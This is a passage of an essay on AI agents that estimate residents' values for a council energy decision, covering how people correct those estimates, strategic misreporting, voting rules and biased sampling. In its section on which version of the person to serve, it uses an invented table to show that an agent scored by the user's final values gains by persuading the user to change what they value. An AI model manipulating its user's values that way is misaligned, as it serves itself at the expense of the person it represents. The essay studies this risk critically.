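People can also have good reasons to change an answer when someone points out a conflict. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, and gave them a financial incentive to answer truthfully. Under one standard rule, independence, if you prefer lottery A to lottery B, you should still prefer A when a coin toss might replace either with the same third lottery. Participants then chose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers let them reconsider, and many changed their choices to fit the rule.

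These participants didn't simply agree with every rule they were shown. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered six control rules, which participants could endorse in the same way as the six standard ones. Sixty per cent of participants endorsed all the standard rules, and 64.5% endorsed none of the control rules. On average, participants endorsed about five standard rules and fewer than one control rule. But they may still have changed their choices because being shown an inconsistency is embarrassing.

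*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) makes a similar point, describing such experiments as involving a kind of "education" or "preaching". It also suggests that people may break the rules on purpose and think they are right to. Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment could express this view by withdrawing their endorsement of a rule instead of changing their choice. But the usual classification can't identify those who merely gave in. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, which builds on the same design, counts people as having made a mistake if they revise a choice to comply with the rule, which would include someone who complied to please the researcher.

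Suppose our resident says that nobody should have to pay for energy measures they can't afford, then votes for a flat charge on every household. The agent points out the conflict, and the resident changes their vote. If this is a repair, the resident should apply the same principle to new cases, such as a flat charge for water, when the agent isn't there. If they only gave in, they will probably go back to voting as before. The vote on a new case should come some weeks later, because a resident who remembers the conversation may stay consistent with it for a while.

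As another check, researchers could tell some residents about a conflict that doesn't exist and count how many change their votes anyway. If 60% revise after real conflicts and 40% after invented ones, compliance could account for up to two thirds of the revisions after real conflicts. It would also help to make it equally easy for residents to change the vote, give up the principle, or keep both and explain why. A resident who keeps both may have a value the agent missed. For example, they may support the flat charge because they think a means test would humiliate their neighbours.

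Sometimes people have no earlier view to correct. CoPref, a model from June 2026, describes users who can't say what they want until they learn more about the subject. It draws on a distinction in economics between qualities that buyers can check in advance, discover through use or must take on trust. In a shopping test with users who behave as CoPref describes, none of five leading AI models got more than 56% of its recommendations right after five turns of conversation. The AI models could find suitable products, but users learned too little from the conversations about what they wanted.

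Buying a product is much narrower than ranking values, but a resident may have the same difficulty. They can't say how much of a saving on their bills they would give up to keep a landscape unspoilt if they don't know how large a solar park is or how much it would save, so a blind answer would mean little. The agent could explain the options first, ask for an answer and only then show its estimate. Its choice of facts would still influence the resident, as Rahman and colleagues found with neutral chatbots, but the resident would at least be responding to information about energy rather than to a claim about themselves.

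### Which version of the person should the agent serve?

If the exchange changes someone's values, that person may judge the change differently before and after it happens. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) models such cases formally. In the standard model, an agent takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, ends up in situation $s_{t+1}$, and a fixed function $R$ scores the result. The paper replaces $R$ with a family of functions $R_\theta$, where $\theta$ represents what the person values at the time. The agent's actions can change $\theta$, so the same step can be good under the old values and bad under the new ones.

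A riggable agent, like the child who picks which parent to ask, influences what it learns about its goal. Here the agent can change the person whose values set the goal. Designers then have to choose which values should score the agent's plan. Two obvious candidates are the initial values $\theta_0$ and the final values $\theta_T$:

$$U_{\text{initial}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\qquad U_{\text{final}}=\sum_t R_{\theta_T}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

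Suppose our resident starts out putting cost first, and the agent can talk them into putting the climate first before it recommends a policy. The scores below are invented:

| Agent's plan | Score by initial values | Score by final values |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the resident's values alone, recommend the cheap policy | 6 | 6 |
| Leave the resident's values alone, recommend the green policy | 2 | 2 |
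| Persuade the resident, recommend the green policy | 2 | 9 |
| Persuade the resident, recommend the cheap policy | 6 | 3 |

An agent that maximises the final score will persuade the resident to put the climate first, because that makes the resident easier to satisfy. Scoring each step by the values the resident holds at the time gives the same result here, because the policy arrives after the persuasion and is scored by the changed values.

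Using the resident's initial values removes that incentive, but it leaves the agent indifferent between the first plan and the last. The agent could change the resident's mind and then recommend a policy they no longer want. It would also keep recommending the cheap policy if the resident had come to care about the climate through their own reading.

The third candidate is the resident's reflective values. Serving them allows the resident to change their mind for good reasons, but somebody has to decide which kinds of reflection count. The resident's later approval can't settle this, because a resident whom the agent has persuaded will tend to approve of the change. Requiring approval from both the earlier and the later resident would block the third plan, which the earlier resident scores at 2 instead of 6. But it would also block many changes that come from learning something true, whenever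 the earlier resident would have disliked the result.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. They also show that existing alignment methods can reward an agent for questionable influence when people's values can change.

An agent that only estimates values still has to decide which answer to record. It should use the blind answer if the standard is the resident's initial values, and the latest answer if the standard is their final values. For reflective values, the closest evidence may be an answer the resident gives weeks later, without the agent, after time to learn more and argue with other people. The agent can also ask at the start what kinds of influence the resident will accept. A resident can agree to read about heating costs and emissions without agreeing in advance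 to accept the ranking that results.

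## What changes when the estimates feed a collective decision?

A council that wants to know what the whole town values has to combine its estimates of the residents, so one person's correction also affects their neighbours. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) proposes that an AI representative is good if the group reaches the same outcome with it as with the person it stands in for. By that standard, an error in the estimate of our resident can be harmless if it doesn't change which policy wins, but even a small error can change the result of a close vote.

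### Choosing which model votes for you

In 2018, the Pittsburgh non-profit 412 Food Rescue sent surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff picked the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) had the people involved build models that would vote on where each donation should go. They began with 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting one couple as a single volunteer) and six donors.

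Each participant first made 40 to 50 choices between two hypothetical recipients, which differed on factors such as travel time, poverty rate and weeks since the last donation. A program used these choices to build a model of how each participant weighted the factors. In a second session, participants wrote their own rules by giving points to each factor. Some participants changed their minds as they wrote the rules. One volunteer realised he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their models.

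Fifteen people stayed to the end and chose between their two models. They didn't know which was which, but they saw how well each had predicted their answers to 50 new comparisons, and a researcher took them through the cases where the models disagreed. Ten picked the learned model and five picked their own rules.

This is a better test than most because the new comparisons were held out. Across the 14 people with complete results, the learned models predicted an average of 83% of the answers, and the written rules predicted 78%. But many people had retrained the learned model after writing their rules, so it reflected their later thinking. Participants also saw the scores before choosing between the models, so their choice isn't independent evidence that the model they chose was accurate.

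One man from a recipient organisation chose rules that were right 76% of the time over a learned model that was right 90% of the time, because he thought policy should follow from principles. A staff member chose her learned model, which favoured short journeys, over her rules, which favoured poorer areas, because she decided the model was closer to what mattered in practice. Both had found a gap between their dispositions and something like their reflective values, and they made opposite choices about which should count in the vote.

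The models voted by the Borda rule. With $m$ options, a model gives $m-k$ points to the option it ranks in place $k$, and the option with the most points wins. Participants thought some groups should count for more, and on average they suggested giving the three staff members 46% of the vote and the six donors 11%. One staff member's model therefore counted about eight times as much as one donor's.

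The vote used all 23 models, including those of the eight people who had dropped out before they could choose between two models. Those eight included four of the six donors and no staff, so the donors, who had the least influence, had also checked their models the least.

In a simulation with 1,760 past donations, the combined models spread food more evenly than the staff had, sent more of it to poorer areas and slightly shortened the typical journey. This shows that the method can produce sensible policy, but not that the checking mattered, since Lee and colleagues did not report whether the recommendations would have changed if the vote had used the model each person rejected.

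### Editing a card until it fits

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) let people correct a written description of their values. The 500 participants matched the US population on age, sex and political affiliation. Each talked with a chatbot built on GPT-4 about how an AI assistant should answer a difficult message, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. The chatbot asked participants what they would pay attention to in such a choice and wrote the answer up as a "values card", which they could edit until they were satisfied. In total, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

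GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a character moved from one participant's value to another's, and other participants judged whether the character had become wiser. If most of them agreed, the researchers drew a link from the first value to the second. After they merged duplicate cards, the resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 links. It is meant to guide the training of a language model.

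Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented, and 89% thought their value ended up in a fair position in the graph. Participants gave both endorsements after editing their cards. Klingefjord and colleagues did not test the cards against held-out choices, record what people valued before the chat or ask them again later. They also acknowledge that a convincing story from GPT-4 might sway the votes. The study is good evidence that people accept the process, but it doesn't show whether the cards describe how anyone chooses.

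The format also limits what people can correct. Something only counts as a value in this format if it isn't merely a means to something else. If our resident said "a lower bill", the chatbot would probably ask what the money was for, and the card might end up describing security for their family. That may well be the deeper value, but the card has no place for how much more the resident would pay for green power, which the council also needs to know.

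*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which builds on this method, warns that after a long dialogue with an AI system, it becomes hard to distinguish what people would have said themselves from suggestions they merely accepted. The paper applies this warning to values written as free text and presents structured cards as more resistant. The structure may prevent slogans, but a language model still drafts the card, so the participant is still reacting to a suggestion.

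### Agents that speak while their users are away

A newer platform goes further by letting agents take part in debates their users may not know about. In *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), each agent interviews its user, keeps notes, and later writes opinions and ranks proposed statements on the user's behalf. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has submitted, and a weekly email points them to something worth checking. Of the 91 people whose platform-run agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had revised one.

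There are signs that the agents were inaccurate, so the small number of revisions may not be reassuring. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes resembled each other more (average similarity 0.745) than opinions written after an interview on the topic (0.649). In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, so the comparison is rough, but the language model seems to have filled gaps in the notes with its own default view. Combining many such opinions wouldn't remove the error, because the agents share it.

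The platform also can't distinguish a user who edits an opinion to fix a mistake from one who has changed their mind, perhaps after reading the group's statement. Low and colleagues suggest asking the user. Correcting the agent's notes affects only what it writes next. Its earlier opinions on similar topics stay in their debates until the user finds and edits each one, so users with more active agents have more opinions to check.

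A language model chooses which action the weekly email highlights by judging which one is most likely to misrepresent the user. Such judgments may be unreliable. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), 4,500 people each gave an opinion and then rated an AI-written summary of many opinions, partly on how well it represented their own. Ratings from off-the-shelf language models had only a limited correlation with the people's ratings, though a small model trained on human ratings did better.

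### Correcting to win

Everyone so far has wanted an accurate estimate. Once the estimates decide something, a participant may prefer an inaccurate one that helps their side.

Suppose ten residents weight sustainability as follows, on a scale from 0 to 100: 20, 25, 30, 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 70 and 80. Our resident is at 60. The higher the group's figure, the more the council will spend on green policies, and each resident wants that figure to be as close as possible to their own.

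| Our resident reports | Average of the ten | Median of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (the truth) | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| 100 | 51.5 | 47.5 |
| 0 | 41.5 | 42.5 |

Under averaging, a false correction from 60 to 100 moves the result by $(100-60)/10=4$ points in the direction the resident wants. The same exaggeration doesn't change the median, which depends only on the middle of the list, because the resident is above the middle either way. The resident could move the median by claiming a value below the middle, but only away from what they want.

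Other residents can exaggerate too. If all ten know roughly where the average will fall, those who want it higher will report 100 and those who want it lower will report 0. Here, five end up reporting 100 and five reporting 0. The average is then 50, close to the 47.5 that honest reports would give, but the individual profiles are useless, and a council that looked only at the average might never notice.

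The median has problems too. With ten people, it is usually the midpoint between the fifth and sixth numbers, so the resident at 50 could report 100 and raise the result from 47.5 to 50. Always using the fifth number would fix that. A harder problem arises when the weights have to add up to a fixed total. If three residents each put all 100 points on a different value, the median for every value is zero. The council would have to rescale the medians, which can bring back the incentive to exaggerate.

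Voters can also manipulate the Borda rule, as a modified example from Lee and colleagues shows. One voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, so b wins with 3 points to a's 2 and c's 1. If the first voter falsely moves b to last place, all three options tie on 2. Lee and colleagues thought this was no threat to their project because each model would vote on many decisions that nobody could foresee, which makes it hard to rig a particular donation. But a staff member who wanted shorter journeys could overstate how much travel time matters to them in every comparison, and with 15% of the vote they would push every later decision toward shorter journeys.

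The same issue arises in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's possible answers, and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how, when the standard method doesn't record who these people are or why they differ, it in effect combines their preferences by a Borda count, which can give them a reason to misreport what they prefer.

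Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that a single strategic person can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, this person disagrees with everyone else and pretends to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody. The method gives that feature a lot of weight, which makes the result worse for everyone else.

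A method is strategyproof if nobody can ever do better by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total benefit for $k$ people, so a tenth for ten people. Their proof uses a classic theorem about voting, by which a strategyproof rule must either always follow the same person or always choose between the same two options. Either kind of rule can pick an option that gives the group far less than the best possible total benefit.

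They avoid the worst case by assuming that the model can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. They then estimate each person's weights separately and take the median for each feature, with some caution where the estimates are uncertain. This removes most of the incentive to lie, and with enough people and data the result approaches the best possible one. The assumption fits our council poorly, though, because money spent on insulation can't also go on solar panels.

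These theorems cover what self-interested people could do, but not how often anyone does it. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) points out that methods for learning which workers to trust largely assume honest reports, so they could miss dishonest ones. The temptation to misreport should be weaker in a large group. Among the 1,376 residents in the Dutch energy consultation, moving one report from 60 to 100 would raise the average by only 0.03 points.

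### Looking good

A resident may also correct a profile to make a good impression, which psychologists call social desirability. Putting cost first makes the resident look rather stingy, and moving sustainability to the top takes only a second. This motive doesn't weaken as the group grows, because the resident benefits from how the profile looks, whatever the council does.

No study appears to have directly tested whether people edit an agent's estimate towards values they would like others to see. In the closest work, Lee and colleagues suggest that people expressed more idealistic views when writing rules than when choosing between recipients. Some participants found choosing emotional because it reminded them of real organisations. But idealistic rules could come from sincere reflection as easily as from a wish to look generous in front of the researcher. A direct test would tell a random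 half of participants that their neighbours will see their profiles, then compare the two halves' edits.

*Full-Stack Alignment* argues that social pressure already affects how people state their values, and that slogans such as "Family Values" may mainly signal which side someone is on. Klingefjord and colleagues' chatbot dealt with slogans by asking about choices people had made themselves. Participants later rated how well the values on their cards expressed what they cared about, and these ratings were unrelated to how ideological their first messages had been. So the chatbot could apparently get past slogans without alienating people. This doesn't establish that the cards were sincere, and the researchers say their evidence of robustness covers only well-meaning participants.

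Taking the median doesn't remove a bias that all residents share. If everyone adds 10 points to look good, the median rises by exactly 10, whereas it may not move at all if only one resident adds 40. Collecting blind answers doesn't prevent this shared bias either.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that researchers should establish that people's answers in training data measure real preferences before worrying about how to combine them. A voting rule can't distinguish a resident who disagrees with the neighbours from one who had no settled view and picked a presentable answer.

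### Who corrects, and who gets asked

Even when every correction is honest and accurate, corrections can make the agent's estimate of a town's average worse. Suppose half of 100 residents put a weight of 70 on sustainability and the other half put 30. The agent estimates 60 and 40, placing everyone closer to the average than they are. Each estimate is off by 10, but the errors cancel, so the estimated town average of 50 is exactly right.

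Now suppose that 40% of the first group correct their estimates and only 10% of the second group do, perhaps because keen environmentalists are more interested in an energy consultation. The typical individual error falls from 10 to 7.5, but the town's average rises to 51.5, and the residents who care least about sustainability have the least accurate profiles. The agent could avoid skewing the average by asking a random sample of residents to check their estimates, then adjusting the town's figure by the average correction in that sample.

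Corrections are rare enough that differences between the users who make them and those who don't could bias a collective decision. Only eight of the 91 Habermolt users (9%) had revised an opinion, about the same share as edited their film profiles on MovieLens. Low and colleagues do not report how the eight differed from the rest, so the direction of any bias in the platform's results is unknown.

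Theory gives some idea of who will bother. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model two people whose AI representatives start from a default view $\mu$ of what people want. If person $m$ has preference $\theta_m$ and reveals an amount $\alpha_m$ about themselves, their representative expresses on average

$$\lambda(\alpha_m)\,\theta_m+[1-\lambda(\alpha_m)]\,\mu$$

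where $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as they reveal more. The group decision is the average of the two representatives' positions. Each person wants it close to their own preference, with the loss growing as the square of the distance, but revealing things takes effort. If the other person reveals nothing, the benefit of a first small disclosure is proportional to $(\theta_m-\mu)^2$. Someone twice as far from the default therefore has four times as much reason to speak up, and someone close to it may say nothing.

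Two people on opposite sides of the default compete, since each disclosure by one pulls the decision away from what the other wants. When two people are on the same side, the one closer to the default can leave the disclosing to the other. So the agent could end up with a good profile of a committed environmentalist and a mostly default one of a milder neighbour. In a town of 1,376, the same model would make the first disclosure worth 1/688 of what it is worth between two people. Residents who still correct their profiles probably have some reason other than changing the result.

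The agent, or whoever runs it, can also bias the results by choosing whom to ask. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) studied this in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, using recorded judgments about whether a chatbot's replies were safe. They used people's past judgments to predict who would call which kind of reply unsafe, then assigned people to replies to get as many "unsafe" verdicts as possible. Everyone judged honestly, and the reassignment didn't change how many replies each person judged or the number and demographic mix of judges for each reply.

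Models trained on these judgments flagged more new replies as unsafe than models trained on judgments from assignments that ignored past judgments. The increase was 63 percentage points in one of four tests and 5 to 9 points in the other three, though the margin of error for one of the smaller increases included zero. In a second dataset, on hazards in road videos, the researchers could steer ratings by about 3.5 points out of 100 in either direction.

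A council could therefore count the same number of corrections from every neighbourhood and still get a slanted result. The agent might show "sustainability first" mainly to residents who are likely to object, and "cost first" mainly to those who are likely to leave it uncorrected. On the road videos, Liu and colleagues reduced the steering by setting some assignments by a rule that ignored past judgments. Choosing at random whom to ask for corrections should help in the same way.

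### A claim to contest the record

Even if a careful study found that corrections did not make the estimates more accurate, the council might still owe residents a way to correct them. The council will act partly in residents' name, and people can reasonably object to what others say on their behalf. Similarly, a forecaster who could predict nearly every ballot in an election would have no right to fill in the ballots for voters.

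The man in the food project chose the rules even though he knew that the other model predicted his answers better, because he didn't want those answers to set policy. If Lee and colleagues had overruled him, they would have predicted his choices more accurately but had less right to say they were representing him.

Participation can also change how people see the institution. Participants in Lee and colleagues' project said that involving several groups made the algorithm seem fairer. *The Right to AI* (2025), which argues that people should have a right to help shape AI systems, cites the project as evidence that involvement builds trust, but warns that repeated consultation without results wears people out. How much people trust an institution isn't a reliable sign of how well it represents them. One volunteer called the food algorithm fair because everyone had contributed, yet trusted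 the organisation less after learning that its staff gave little weight to what she cared about most.

The main reply to this argument is that a distorted estimate also misrepresents people, even if they helped produce it. If our resident merely goes along with the agent's "sustainability first", their approval makes the estimate harder to challenge later. Low and colleagues worry that agents that misrepresent their users could distort collective decisions while giving the appearance of broad participation, and that the people affected might never find out.

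This reply is a strong argument against treating every correction as the truth, but a weaker one against letting people object at all. The council can keep the blind answer, the agent's estimate and the resident's objection side by side. *Voices in the Loop* (2026) proposes something similar for a public register of participatory AI projects, where people could attach corrections and disputes to a record and a log would show where each entry came from. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes another safeguard, which keeps each contributor's model separate and lets the contributor withdraw it. Withdrawing would stop the council from misrepresenting our resident, but it would also leave the resident with no say. If mostly dissatisfied residents withdrew, the remaining profiles would no longer represent the town.

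The resident's claim also has to fit with everyone else's, so it gives them a say over what the council records as their view, but not extra influence. If they move sustainability from 60 to 100 to win, the neighbour who honestly reported 20 also has a complaint.
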